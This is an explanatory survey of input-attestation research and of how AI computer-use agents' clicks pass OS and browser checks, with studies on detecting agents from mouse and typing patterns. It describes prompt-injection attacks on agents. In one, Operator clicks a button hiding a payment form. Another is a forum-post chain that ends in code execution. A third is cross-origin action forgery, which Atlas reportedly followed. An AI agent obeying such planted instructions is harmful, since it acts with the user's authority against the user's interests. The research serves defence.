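| **The check reports synthetic input** | Someone uses dictation, an on-screen keyboard or switch control; a technician gives remote support | Malware clicks "Allow"; a scheduled script fills in a form |

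Whether input is classified as hardware or synthetic can depend more on the equipment than on the person. A technician who clicks through remote-support software produces synthetic input, but the same clicks made through a networked KVM switch are hardware input. Refusing all synthetic input doesn't solve this, because a USB stick that poses as a keyboard still produces hardware input.

### Signing a request soon after a keypress

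Several research groups have tried to learn more from hardware input by tying it to a particular action. In *Not-a-Bot* (2009), Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a way for a server to tell whether someone had been using the computer that sent it an email or web request. They wanted to reduce spam, fake ad clicks, and floods of requests that overload websites. Much of this traffic came from botnets, networks of computers that an attacker has infected.

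The system uses input attestation, in which a trusted component signs a statement that physical input occurred. This component, called the attester, is a program of fewer than 500 lines. It runs beneath the operating system, in the software that manages virtual machines, so malware that controls the operating system can't alter it. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module protects the attester's signing key and releases it only if the attester's code is unchanged.

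An email gets its attestation in four steps:

1. The email program sends the attester a hash of the finished message, which is a short code computed from its contents.
2. The attester checks how long ago it last saw a keypress or mouse click, and refuses if the gap is too long. The usual limit is one second.
3. Otherwise it signs the hash, together with a number that prevents reuse, and waits at least a second before signing anything else.
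4. The receiving server checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the message.

Android's event verification also relies on a signature, but an attestation's signature covers the message itself, and a remote server can check it. An attestation also improves on a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, because it comes from one computer and covers one message, while spammers can pass a CAPTCHA to somebody else to solve.

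Gummadi and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation that combined a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel with records of spam and other bot traffic. In the worst case they simulated, the bot saved up its requests until the person touched the keyboard or mouse. Even then, spam that got past a filter fell by more than 92%, and the filter rejected no genuine mail. The system also gave low priority to more than 89% of the flood requests and refused more than 87% of the fake advertisement clicks. The spam result depends partly on the filter, because genuine mail would carry an attestation and an email provider could treat everything else much more strictly.

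The bot can still get spam signed. The attester detects that somebody pressed a key but not what the key was for, so a bot can request a signature within a second of the keypress and use up that keypress before the email program does. The one-second wait limits the bot to 3,600 signatures an hour, even if the person types without stopping. This constrains a spammer who wants to send tens of thousands of messages in a few hours, but not a thief who needs only one signature to make a bank transfer.

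The researchers considered comparing each message with the keys the user had recently pressed. They decided against it because people switch between windows, delete words and overwrite text, and an attester that tracked all this would no longer be small and simple.

### Opening the camera soon after a click

*Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) uses timing to protect the camera, microphone, clipboard and screen contents on a Linux desktop. It relies on the X server and the kernel to authenticate input, so it fails if malware gains control of either. Its modified X server ignores synthetic events when recording user activity. Because XTEST events are not marked as synthetic, the server also records which extension or driver created each event.

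When hardware input reaches a program's window, the X server notifies the kernel which program received it and when. If the program then requests the microphone, the kernel allows it only if less than two seconds have passed since the input. The researchers found that a limit below one second could block legitimate programs. When a program gets access to the camera, microphone or screen, a notice appears above all other windows. It includes a picture the user chose in advance, which makes the notice hard for malware to imitate.

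Often one process receives a click and another needs the camera. For example, a browser's main window may receive the click while a separate process runs the video call. When a process starts another process or sends it a message, the kernel therefore copies the time of the last input to that other process.

The researchers tested 58 programs that use the camera, microphone or screen, and 50 that use the clipboard. They found none that stopped working, but delayed screenshots no longer worked because the click had expired by the time the tool took the picture. The system also blocked Skype from opening the camera when the computer started up.

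In a further test, 46 computer science students made a Skype call, and all of them found it the same as usual. A hidden program then tried to use the camera while they searched the web. Overhaul blocked the attempt and displayed an alert. Twenty-four students stopped to report the alert, 16 noticed it but carried on, and 6 did not notice it.

One of the researchers also ran specially written spyware on two of their own computers for 21 days. It collected passwords and pictures of a bank account page on the unprotected computer, and nothing on the protected one. This is good evidence that the system stops spyware that stays hidden and receives no input. The experiment didn't test spyware inside a program, such as a game, that the user clicks on for other reasons. Each click would give that program two seconds to record sound or capture the screen. Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that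 their system can't match each event to a precise intention, and they rely on the alert to expose this kind of misuse.

*AWare*, a later paper on protecting sensors, raises another objection to systems of this type: a malicious program may use a click meant for another program by making its request first. Overhaul should prevent the simplest version of this attack because it records which program received the click. But its rule about messages may still allow other versions, because if the clicked program sends the malware a message, directly or through a service that relays messages, the kernel would treat the malware as having received recent input too.

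### How much a recent keypress proves

Not-a-Bot and Overhaul both assume that if an action closely follows a keypress, the person probably meant it. This assumption is most plausible when input is rare. If somebody presses one key in an hour and a program opens the camera half a second later, the two events are probably connected.

Overhaul's two-second limit never runs out for someone who presses a key every second and a half, and people usually type much faster than that. Their word processor could therefore open the microphone at any time while they write. Not-a-Bot is looser in this respect because it doesn't consider which program received the key, so typing in the word processor would let a bot send email. The bot doesn't need to watch the keyboard, because it can keep requesting an attestation until the attester grants one.

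The timing of hardware input shows that someone was present, or at least that a device was active. This is enough to catch a bot that sends mail from an unattended computer, but it is little help in detecting malware that acts while the user is busy with something else.

A timing rule can also reject an action the person wanted, as it did with the delayed screenshots. Not-a-Bot partly solves this for scripts that send mail later by having the user press a reserved key combination and enter the number of messages to approve in advance. The user can't approve the messages' contents, because the script hasn't written them yet, and a bot that impersonates the script can use the approvals.

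### Giving a button a fixed meaning

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), relied on what the user clicked instead of when. In their system, a program that needs the camera places a button called an access control gadget in its window. A trusted part of the system draws the button and responds to it. When the user clicks the button, the system immediately takes one picture and gives it to the program. The program can't save the permission and use it later, when the camera is pointing at something else.

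The kernel delivers input from physical devices to the program in use and doesn't let programs create input for each other. To prevent clickjacking, it activates a gadget only after the whole gadget has been visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. The kernel greys out and disables a gadget if another window covers any part of it.

Keyboard shortcuts and spoken commands can grant permission in the same way. The researchers count the microphone as a physical device, so someone who can't use a mouse could say "Take a picture", and the kernel would accept it as real input. A recording of the same words might work too.

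Roesner and colleagues built a prototype, but their main security figures come from analysing known flaws. They collected 631 published vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox and selected those that involved access to the user's devices or data. They judged that the design would have prevented 36 of 44 such flaws in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. They also examined 100 popular Android apps and concluded that 95 could work without permanent access to anything sensitive. In a survey of 186 people, most believed that an app couldn't use a resource such as the camera until they pressed the relevant button. The gadgets work this way, but Android did not at the time.

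Malware can no longer use just any click, but it can trick the user into clicking a gadget. One example from the research is a noughts-and-crosses game that uses location buttons as its circles. A game could also get the clipboard's contents by promising a win to anyone who presses Ctrl-V. In both cases a person really pressed the right control but meant to play a game.

The gadgets also require developers to change their programs. Onarlioglu and colleagues designed Overhaul to work with existing software and accept weaker protection as a result.

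### Comparing what was on the screen with what was sent

Even a deliberate click on "Send" doesn't show what the person meant to send. In *Gyrus* (2014), Jang, Chung and colleagues describe a user who sends a friend $2 through PayPal while malware changes the payment to $2,000 for a stranger. The user clicked the correct button just before the payment went out, so neither the timing nor the choice of button reveals the change.

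Gyrus runs Windows inside a virtual machine and assumes that malware may control all of it. The trusted software is outside the virtual machine, where it receives keyboard and mouse input before Windows does and can draw over anything that Windows displays. It protects a payment as follows:

1. A helper program inside Windows reads the text boxes on the screen through UI Automation and passes their contents to Gyrus.
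2. Gyrus draws the same text over the original boxes. Malware could make the helper supply the wrong text, but the user would then see the wrong text and could correct it.
3. When the user clicks the button that sends the payment, Gyrus stores the recipient and amount that it was displaying.
4. A filter on the network connection decrypts the outgoing request and lets it through only if the recipient and amount match the stored ones.

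The filter compares content rather than timing, so an email can wait in a queue for hours and still pass. Text that has scrolled out of view is harder to protect, because the user wouldn't see malware changing it. Gyrus tracks such changes and turns the border of the text box from green to red. If the user pastes in more text than fits on the screen, they have to scroll through it to be sure it is right.

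This method should also handle dictation better than the timing systems do. Gyrus checks the text on the screen however it got there, so a dictated email should pass if the user sends it with a physical click. Someone who controls the computer entirely by voice would still have a problem, because Gyrus requires the final click or keypress to come from a physical device.

Jang and colleagues tried Gyrus with Windows Live Mail, the chat program Digsby, Gmail, Facebook and PayPal. They report that it blocked every attack they tested and caused no noticeable delay. Before Gyrus can protect an application, though, someone has to write a description of its buttons, text boxes and network messages. Gyrus also can't easily support applications that encode their text in a complicated or secret way.

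Malware inside Windows can still read everything the user types. It could steal a password and make a payment from another computer that doesn't run Gyrus, as the researchers acknowledge. Gyrus also redraws only the editable text, so the labels around the boxes still come from Windows, and malware might change them to mislead the user about what they are filling in. Fraud can also happen without malware, for example when a forged invoice gives a thief's address. The user may type it in, see it on the screen and send the money, and Gyrus will detect no mismatch.

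A reprogrammed USB stick is a problem for all four systems because they trust input from physical devices. Not-a-Bot explicitly excludes custom input hardware from the attacks it considers, and Overhaul assumes that the hardware is not malicious. A security key could require a touch on the key itself, which the stick can't produce by typing. Gyrus would display the stick's text accurately, but that helps only if somebody is there to read it.

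## What each check reports when an AI agent acts

A computer-use agent can't press a physical key, so all its input is synthetic, including the clicks its user asked for. The checks' results for a click depend on the agent's control path, the route by which an action the agent chose becomes an input event.

### One click by four control paths

Suppose a user asks an agent on a Windows PC to book a restaurant table. The agent has reached a page in Chrome with a "Confirm" button, and the model outputs an instruction to click it. The program that carries out the model's instructions can produce that click in at least four ways.

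An AI agent can click the mouse by calling SendInput. Windows sets the injected flag on the press and the release, but Chrome still dispatches trusted events to the page, and the mousedown event gives the page user activation.

The program can instead use the accessibility interface, which screen readers use to examine and operate other programs. It finds the button by name in the browser's description of the page and asks the browser to press it. No mouse event passes through Windows, so Windows has nothing to flag. The browser dispatches the resulting click itself, so the click should be trusted under the DOM Standard's definition. User activation is less certain, because the HTML Standard ties it to events such as mousedown, and a press requested this way may produce only a click. Browsers have a good reason to grant it anyway, because otherwise they could block a window that a screen-reader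 user tries to open by pressing a button.

The program can also connect to Chrome through the DevTools protocol. In Chromium's protocol definition, a click takes two commands, one for the press and one for the release, each with a position on the page. The caller can set the timestamp and choose whether the pointer is a mouse or a pen, so a page can't rely on those fields to identify the source. Chrome creates the events internally, and Windows never handles them.

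Chromium's definition doesn't mention isTrusted, but *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents generate trusted events when they drive Chrome through Playwright, an automation library. According to the paper, most current web agents use Playwright or a close equivalent built on the DevTools protocol. The protocol also has a command for inserting text that doesn't come from a key press, such as an emoji. If an agent fills in a form with this command, the page may have no key events to check.

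WebDriver, a standard interface for controlling browsers in tests, produces similar results. The source code of Mozilla's Firefox describes WebDriver's actions as "virtualized device input to the web browser".

Finally, an extension's content script can find the button and dispatch a click on it. The browser sets isTrusted to false, and the click doesn't give the page user activation. A script can avoid the problem by submitting the form directly. An extension can also ask for access to the DevTools protocol, and clicks it makes that way are trusted.

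| Control path | Injected flag on Windows | isTrusted on the click | User activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SendInput | Set | true | Yes |
| Accessibility interface | No event to flag | Probably true | Uncertain |
| DevTools protocol or WebDriver | No event to flag | true | Probably yes, from the trusted mousedown |
| Script in an extension | No event to flag | false | None from this click |

"Probably" marks an entry inferred from the DOM and HTML Standards. On other operating systems, only the injected-flag column changes. For example, a click posted on macOS carries the sender's process ID, while an application under Wayland receives no mark of injection.

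It can be hard to tell which row applies to a given product. MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature* reports that Codex, OpenAI's agent, works from an app's accessibility description, while Claude's desktop app simulates clicks on the screen. This is a journalist's understanding from April 2026, and Claude has changed since. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that on recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows without taking over the pointer. It might do this through the accessibility interface or by posting events to one application, and Anthropic doesn't specify which.

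The same agent may also use different paths for different tasks. Claude Cowork, the desktop agent that page describes, first looks for a connector, which exchanges data directly with a service such as Gmail. If there is none, it may use a browser, and it operates the screen only as a last resort. When Claude uses a connector, the service receives a request without a click before it, so none of the checks applies.

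### Why the page and the operating system disagree

When an agent clicks through SendInput, Windows marks the click as injected, but the page still receives it as a trusted event. A click sent through the DevTools protocol is also trusted, even though Windows never handled it. Both results are correct, because isTrusted shows only that the browser dispatched the event.

Web standards didn't rule this out. In *DOM-Level-3-Events spec doesn't describe how trusted events should be created*, Botalov (2014) complained that a draft of WebDriver required browsers to create trusted events as described in another specification, which didn't explain how. Van Kesteren (2016), an editor of the DOM Standard, commented that no specification contained a binding description of isTrusted, and that each specification that dispatched events had to define it for itself.

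Trusted events are the right choice for a testing tool because the developer wants the page to behave as it would for a user. Agents now use the same tools on other people's websites, whose owners may want to know whether input came from a person or an agent.

A page can check for WebDriver through the property navigator.webdriver, which is true while the browser is under remote control, according to a draft of the W3C's WebDriver specification. The property describes the whole browser, so a page can't use it to tell the agent's click from one the user makes after taking over the mouse. The draft calls the property "complementary to the Evil Bit", a joke proposal from 2003 for attackers to label their own network traffic as malicious. People who run automation honestly will leave the property alone, but whoever controls the browser can usually change the value the page reads.

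### What users grant to agents

When a program refuses synthetic input, the agent has to stop unless the user can approve it in advance. If a website ignores untrusted clicks, an extension that dispatches clicks by script will fail, but the agent's developer may be able to switch to the DevTools protocol and send trusted ones.

On macOS, the usual answer is a standing permission. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex needs Screen Recording to see an app and Accessibility to click and type in it. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* lists the same two permissions for Claude Code, its coding agent. So does the documentation of OpenWork, another agent that operates Mac apps. The three differ in what they ask afterwards:

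| Agent | macOS permissions | Approval for each app |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Screen Recording, Accessibility | Yes, and the user can choose "Always allow" |
| Claude Code | Screen Recording, Accessibility | Yes, for the current session |
| OpenWork | Screen Recording, Accessibility | No |

The agent's own software handles approvals for individual apps. According to heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*, the two macOS permissions let Codex do practically anything on the computer, and Codex itself asks which apps it may use. If someone finds a flaw in that part of Codex, macOS will still accept Codex's clicks everywhere the permissions allow. The test version of macOS 27.3 described earlier would move the per-app limit into the operating system.

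OpenAI also says that Codex can't operate terminal apps, authenticate as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts. OpenAI doesn't explain whether macOS blocks clicks on those prompts or Codex never attempts them. If an attacker took control of the Codex app, a restriction in macOS would remain, but one inside the app might not.

Under Anthropic's computer-use feature, Claude Code can view browsers and trading platforms but not operate them, and it can click in terminals but not type. It sends browser tasks to the Claude in Chrome extension if the user has set that up. Claude Code can also operate System Settings, where users manage permissions, if the user approves this after a warning that the app can change system settings.

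Even when a user approves apps one at a time, a click in an approved app can open an unapproved one. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email that opens Chrome when the user has approved only the email app. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening, so an attack that does its damage when the link loads may still succeed.

The permission also applies when nobody is watching the screen. In May 2026 OpenAI documented an optional "locked use" feature, which lets Codex operate apps after the Mac has locked. Codex installs a plug-in that takes part in unlocking the Mac. The user can then start a task from another device, but may not be there to notice an unexpected click.

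Claude Code has one safeguard that works without identifying the source of a keystroke. Pressing Esc anywhere stops the agent, and Claude Code consumes the keystroke before it reaches the application in front. This prevents a hostile instruction from making the agent dismiss a dialog with Esc.

### When the agent follows someone else's instruction

Software that accepts an agent's input also accepts clicks caused by a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads. The injection changes which button the model chooses, but the program around the model sends the click by the same control path. In the booking example, a review further up the page might contain an instruction to select the most expensive menu first. The injected flag, isTrusted and user activation would have the same values for that click as for the one on "Confirm".

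In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe attacks on OpenAI's browser agent Operator and several unnamed agents. In one test, they built a blog page whose "Enter the blog" button lay exactly over a hidden payment form from another site. They asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the button, which submitted a simulated payment from an account that was already signed in. The researchers write that the click was "indistinguishable from a genuine user interaction" in later logs.

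A person would probably have clicked the same button, since it was the only one visible, so the test doesn't show that agents are easier to deceive than people. It is more useful for showing that the log recorded Operator's click as the account owner's. That entry would have been correct if the owner had been tricked into clicking, but an investigator would have had no sign that an agent was involved.

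A longer attack on Operator ended with the attackers' code running inside the container that isolated the agent from other systems:

1. The agent read a forum post that recommended a text editor on the web and gave a folder in which to save files.
2. It installed the editor as a web app, through which it could write to the local file system.
3. It saved two files that told the computer to open spreadsheet files with a command the attackers had chosen.
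4. It downloaded an ordinary spreadsheet file and clicked it in the browser's download tray.

The system treated the last click as the user's decision to open the file and ran the command. Each step might have been harmless in another task, and a check of the click's source would have returned the same result either way. Jones and colleagues argue that systems must distinguish actions the user started from those a model took because of something it read.

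OpenAI has since introduced measures against both attacks. Jones and colleagues don't report how often their attacks succeeded, so their work is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it is. They also reproduced the same kinds of weakness in agents with different designs.

### An agent that can act on every site

The damage from one hostile instruction depends on where else the agent can click. Browsers normally limit such damage through the same-origin policy, which prevents a page on one site from reading or controlling a page on another. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven browsers with built-in or added agents treat this policy. They write that some of these agents effectively become the user.

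In their tests in January and February 2026, Firefox's AI mode received only the text of the current page and couldn't act on the page. ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet could read frames from other sites and enter text when the user asked. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in any page, including inside a frame from another site.

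Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe an attack they call cross-origin action forgery. For instance, an attacker's page gets the agent to fill in and submit a form on the site of the user's bank. The attacker's own script couldn't do this, because the same-origin policy would keep it out of the bank's page. An agent that works through the browser can open that page and click there, and the page will receive a trusted event. The bank's server will also receive a request from the bank's own page with the user's login attached, so the usual defences against forged requests may not help.

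The attack needs a working prompt injection, which the researchers didn't try to develop. They asked each agent to follow the page's instructions, which gave the page more authority than a real attacker could count on. Atlas complied, while the models behind Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack.

That objection is partly fair, but it also confirms the researchers' main point. In these browsers, the same-origin policy now protects users only as well as the model resists hostile instructions. A browser applies the policy the same way every time, but a model that refuses an instruction in one form may follow it in another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now. The products have changed since their tests, so that advice may no longer apply equally to all of them.

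### How much a flagged click tells you

Widespread use of agents also makes the injected flag less informative, even where it works perfectly. An illustrative calculation shows by how much.

Assume that one click in every 1,000 on consent prompts is hostile, and that software injects all of the hostile clicks. Assume also that 2% of legitimate clicks are injected, by dictation software and remote support, for example. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an injected click is hostile is

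(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

The flag has raised the probability from 0.1% to 4.8%, which is enough to justify asking the user for a password. Now suppose that people hand most of their work to an agent that injects its input, and the agent makes 90% of the legitimate clicks. Replacing 0.02 with 0.9 gives a probability of 0.11%, barely above the starting 0.1%. For a million clicks, the numbers are:

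| | 2% of legitimate clicks injected | 90% of legitimate clicks injected |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile clicks, all injected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate injected clicks | 19,980 | 899,100 |
| Legitimate hardware clicks | 979,020 | 99,900 |
| Chance that an injected click is hostile | 4.8% | 0.11% |
| Legitimate clicks refused for each hostile one blocked | About 20 | About 899 |

Refusing every injected click would still block all 1,000 hostile ones, but it would also block so many legitimate clicks that few users would leave the protection on. The figures are invented, and the true rates could be very different, but at any rates the second probability gets closer to the starting one as more legitimate input is injected.

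A defender of the checks can reply that the calculation groups all injected clicks together. An operating system that can identify the agent can accept its clicks and still refuse those of every other program. In the second case above, 99,900 legitimate clicks don't come from the agent. If 2% of those are injected and all 1,000 hostile clicks come from other programs, those programs inject about 2,000 legitimate clicks and 1,000 hostile ones. About one in three of their injected clicks is then hostile, so the check is more useful than it was before the agent arrived.

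This reply holds for ordinary malware, but it is weaker if some of the hostile clicks come through the agent. If half of them do, there will be 500 hostile clicks among roughly 900,000 from the agent, all with the same flag, so the flag can't be used to identify them.

It also requires a system that can recognise the agent. macOS comes closest, because it grants permission to particular programs and records the process that posted an event. The injected flag on Windows doesn't identify the sender, and isTrusted is true for input that any program sends through the DevTools protocol.

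Even on macOS, approval may cover more than the agent. In its Claude Code instructions, Anthropic tells users with a permission problem to check that their terminal app appears in the Screen Recording list. The permission evidently belongs to the terminal, so other software the user starts from it might be able to use the same permission. An attacker who gets a script to run there might not need to deceive the agent.

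### Where the instruction came from

A system would need to identify which text led the model to make each click in order to sort the agent's own clicks. Jones and colleagues list missing input provenance among the basic flaws in agents' design, and they apply the concept of provenance to both what the agent reads and what it does. An agent typically receives the user's request, the text of a web page and the contents of a file without reliable labels for their sources. A sentence in a forum post can therefore influence the agent's plan much as the user's request does.

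The researchers connect this with what they call identity ambiguity and over-delegation. The agent has the user's full authority, often in accounts already signed in, and nothing limits that authority to the current task. A website can't tell whether the user or the agent acted, and the agent may go beyond what the user meant to delegate. They call the result a confused-deputy problem, the same term The Hacker News reported for ClaudeBleed.

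Roesner and Kohlbrenner call for browsers to record the provenance of everything an agent takes in and to control how information and actions pass between sites. This is harder than labelling an input event such as a mouse click, which has one source that the system can record when the click arrives. An agent's decision may depend on the user's request and several pages at once, and the model returns only the action.

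Many agents also write out their reasoning, but a log of it can't settle whose instruction an agent followed. Jones and colleagues don't assume that such text accurately represents what happens inside the model. Software could still stop a click if the agent wrote that it was clicking "Buy" because a review told it to.

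## Recognising an agent from its pattern of input

An agent that works through the DevTools protocol produces trusted events, so isTrusted can't distinguish it from a person, and a website has to use the pattern of input over a whole session instead. Several research groups have reported almost perfect accuracy with this method. Their results are good evidence that current agents behave differently from most people, but weaker evidence that a website could rely on the difference.

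### What a page can measure

A script in the page can listen for mouse and keyboard events and note when each one arrives. This code measures how long a mouse button stays down:

```
let pressedAt;
addEventListener("mousedown", () => { pressedAt = performance.now(); });
addEventListener("mouseup", () => {
    saveDuration(performance.now() - pressedAt);
});
```

It reads the page's own clock because a program connected to the DevTools protocol can set the time on the event itself. Researchers commonly use these behavioural features:

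- **Pointer movement.** A page can count mousemove events per second and check how directly the pointer travels. If it covers 625 pixels to reach a button 500 pixels away, its efficiency is 500/625, or 0.8. A perfectly straight path scores 1.
- **Click duration.** People usually hold the button for about a tenth of a second, with some variation. Automation software often releases it within 10 milliseconds.
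- **Wheel events.** A physical wheel or touchpad produces wheel events as the page scrolls. Software can scroll the page directly, without any.
- **Typing rhythm.** This covers the gap between keys and how long each key stays down.
- **Pauses between actions.** An agent may wait several seconds for its model to respond and then carry out a burst of actions.

A classifier, a model trained on labelled sessions, then combines these measurements into a guess about the visitor.

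### Claude driving Chrome through Playwright

Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude controlling Chrome through Playwright. Claude's ten tasks included filling in a form, logging in, reading Wikipedia and dragging an object. For comparison, they took human sessions from CaptchaSolve30k, a public collection of mouse recordings made while people solved CAPTCHAs. They simulated bots by drawing each feature's value from a chosen statistical distribution.

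They first trained four detectors to separate people from bots, without showing them any agents. When they then tested the detectors on the agent sessions, three of the four made large errors:

| Detector | Agent sessions classified as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| Transformer | 34.5% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined by vote) | 30.0% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another) | 0% |

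Next they trained 30 detectors to classify input as coming from a person, a bot or an agent, using three kinds of model and ten random divisions of the data. No detector missed an agent or labelled a person or bot as one.

Unlike the earlier detectors, the new ones had an "agent" class and were trained on data that included agents. Choudhary and colleagues blame the earlier errors on the lack of an "agent" class, but they accept in a footnote that a two-class detector trained on agents labelled as bots would also catch them. The third class is mainly useful to a website that wants to treat agents differently from other bots.

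The 39.1% figure also depends on the simulated bots, because the detectors learned to classify input by comparing people with those bots. Different bots could have produced a different error rate. The researchers disagree, on the grounds that the people and the agents were real.

The rate of mousemove events and the variation in click duration were enough to detect the agents. Playwright produces few pointer movements, and its clicks all last about the same time. The researchers had also designed four features to capture pauses for the model's reasoning, which they expected to give agents away, but removing all four did not cause the detector to miss any agents. The signal therefore came from the automation software, and the paper describes the detector as identifying "automation pipelines" rather than an agent's thinking.

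The three-class result doesn't show that the detector can distinguish an AI agent from a conventional script using the same software. An ordinary test script run through Playwright should leave much the same traces as Claude, but the simulated bots did not come from Playwright. The experiment also covers only one model and one automation library. The researchers left out agents that inject input through the operating system, and expect detecting them to need a different approach.

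### Differences in task and recording

People solving a CAPTCHA use the mouse almost continuously and don't type or scroll. Claude was filling in forms and reading articles, so a detector could score perfectly just by learning to tell CAPTCHAs from other tasks.

Choudhary and colleagues tested for this by removing the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed and scrolling. The detectors still found every agent from the nine remaining mouse and timing features. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the detectors were labelling any session with typing as an agent. Differences between the tasks could still affect the result, because the remaining features also depend on what somebody is doing.

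The mousemove rate is the clearest example, since it divides the number of mousemove events by the length of the session. Someone who moves the mouse for five seconds might produce 300 events, which is 30 per second in a ten-second CAPTCHA but only 2.5 per second over two minutes of reading. People in the CAPTCHA data averaged about 15 per second, while the researchers gave their scripted bots an average of 2. Someone who is mostly reading could therefore look more like a bot than like the people in the training data.

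The recording methods also differed. The CAPTCHA data consists of regular samples of the pointer's position and button state, typically 240 per second. The researchers reconstructed presses and releases from those samples and converted the movements to 60 points per second. For Claude, they logged the browser's events directly. The same movement could produce different rates and durations under the two methods, and removing features doesn't test for that.

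The detector could have distinguished people from agents by how missing data was recorded. Neither set of recordings contains wheel events, but the variation in scrolling speed was recorded as zero for people and as missing for every agent session, and the detector received a separate marker for missing values. This can't explain the whole result, because the detectors still worked without the scrolling features, but similar differences may remain in other features.

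Choudhary and colleagues also tried making the agent's input look more human, but their detector still identified every session. This may be because the automation software leaves traces that are hard to remove, or because the detector recognised how the researchers recorded the sessions.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to record people and agents doing the same tasks on the same page with the same script.

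### Seven agents and 56 students on one website

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recognised agents from their pattern of input. The researchers built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped for keyboards and replied to a forum thread. Seven agents completed about 1,000 sessions each, and 56 students contributed 546 sessions in total. The agents were ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern.

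The main difference remained. The students produced continuous streams of pointer movements, while every agent produced a single movement at the click location immediately before clicking. A difference in recording can't explain this, because the same script logged both groups. The result supports Choudhary and colleagues' account of the signal and extends it to agents they didn't test.

Typing differed just as clearly:

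| Visitor | How it entered text | Average gap between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Mostly keystrokes | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Skyvern | Direct filling, then keystrokes for the last 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct filling, or keystrokes if told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
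| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | None measured | 67 ms |
| Comet | Pasting | None measured | 3 ms, for a shortcut on Windows |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Pasting | None measured | None measured |

The gaps between the students' keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for each agent that typed. Students also often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

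*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of agents on online surveys in February. Claude entered text without triggering any keyboard events. A website that measures only typing rhythm would then have nothing to measure, although the absence of key events is itself a clue.

The exact timings are less dependable than they appear in the table. Browser Use's code sets an 18-millisecond gap between keys and a 1-millisecond hold, but the page measured a gap of about 5 milliseconds and a hold of about 10. Wang and colleagues think the browser delayed some events and then processed them together. If so, the same agent could produce different timings on a busy computer, and a detector with a fixed threshold might miss it.

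The way each agent scrolled probably depended on how it read the page. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to an element, which suggests they got its position from the page's code. Claude, Comet and the two OpenAI agents scrolled in short bursts, as a program might if it had to inspect one screenful at a time.

### How well the results carry over

Wang and colleagues' classifier had to choose between eight classes: the seven agents and people. They measured its performance with the F1 score, calculated for each class as

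F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where *P* is the share of the classifier's labels that are correct and *R* is the share of that class's sessions that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Behavioural features alone scored 0.9994, while details of the browser and computer, such as fonts and screen size, scored only 0.82. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude could look identical by those details when they ran on the same machine.

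The behavioural score fell sharply when the classifier was trained on two tasks and tested on the third, to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for booking a flight. Some of the loss may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less if a website only needs to tell people from agents. Still, two tasks were too few for the classifier to learn patterns of behaviour that held for a third task on the same site, and a real website will differ from the test site in many more ways.

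Adding the browser details raised the scores on unseen tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97, but these scores may overstate how well the method works on other computers. The students used their own computers, while the local agents ran on a few laboratory machines, so the classifier could partly have learned to recognise those machines. When somebody runs Claude for Chrome on an ordinary laptop, the website receives that laptop's details.

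In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) studied such details without using behaviour. They sent six agents to test sites with different defences against bots. The sites collected each visitor's network address, its browser attributes and the opening message of its encrypted connection. That message lists the options a program supports, which can help to identify the program.

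Accuracy was 60% with the network address alone, 45% with the connection message alone, 93% with browser attributes alone, and 99.3% with all three. Agents running in the cloud were easiest to recognise because each service tends to use the same computers repeatedly. Local agents often had the same connection details as the human visitors, since both used ordinary copies of Chrome.

The human sample was only 40 visits, from the researchers' two machines. Even if the classifier had recognised all 40 correctly, the true error rate for people could still be as high as about 7% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), assuming the visits were independent. The study shows that the six agents differed from one another, but it can't show how often a website would mistake a real customer for an agent.

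In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined network details with behaviour. They gave people, conventional crawlers and six agents the same instructions on a site with some unusual controls. One button appeared only when the pointer passed over its panel, so the researchers could tell whether a visitor moved the pointer or found the button in the page's code. Claude and Gemini had almost identical network traffic but differed in their mouse movements and keystrokes.

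| Study | Agents | Human data | Features | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude through Playwright | CAPTCHA recordings | Behaviour, plus simple browser checks | Every agent found |
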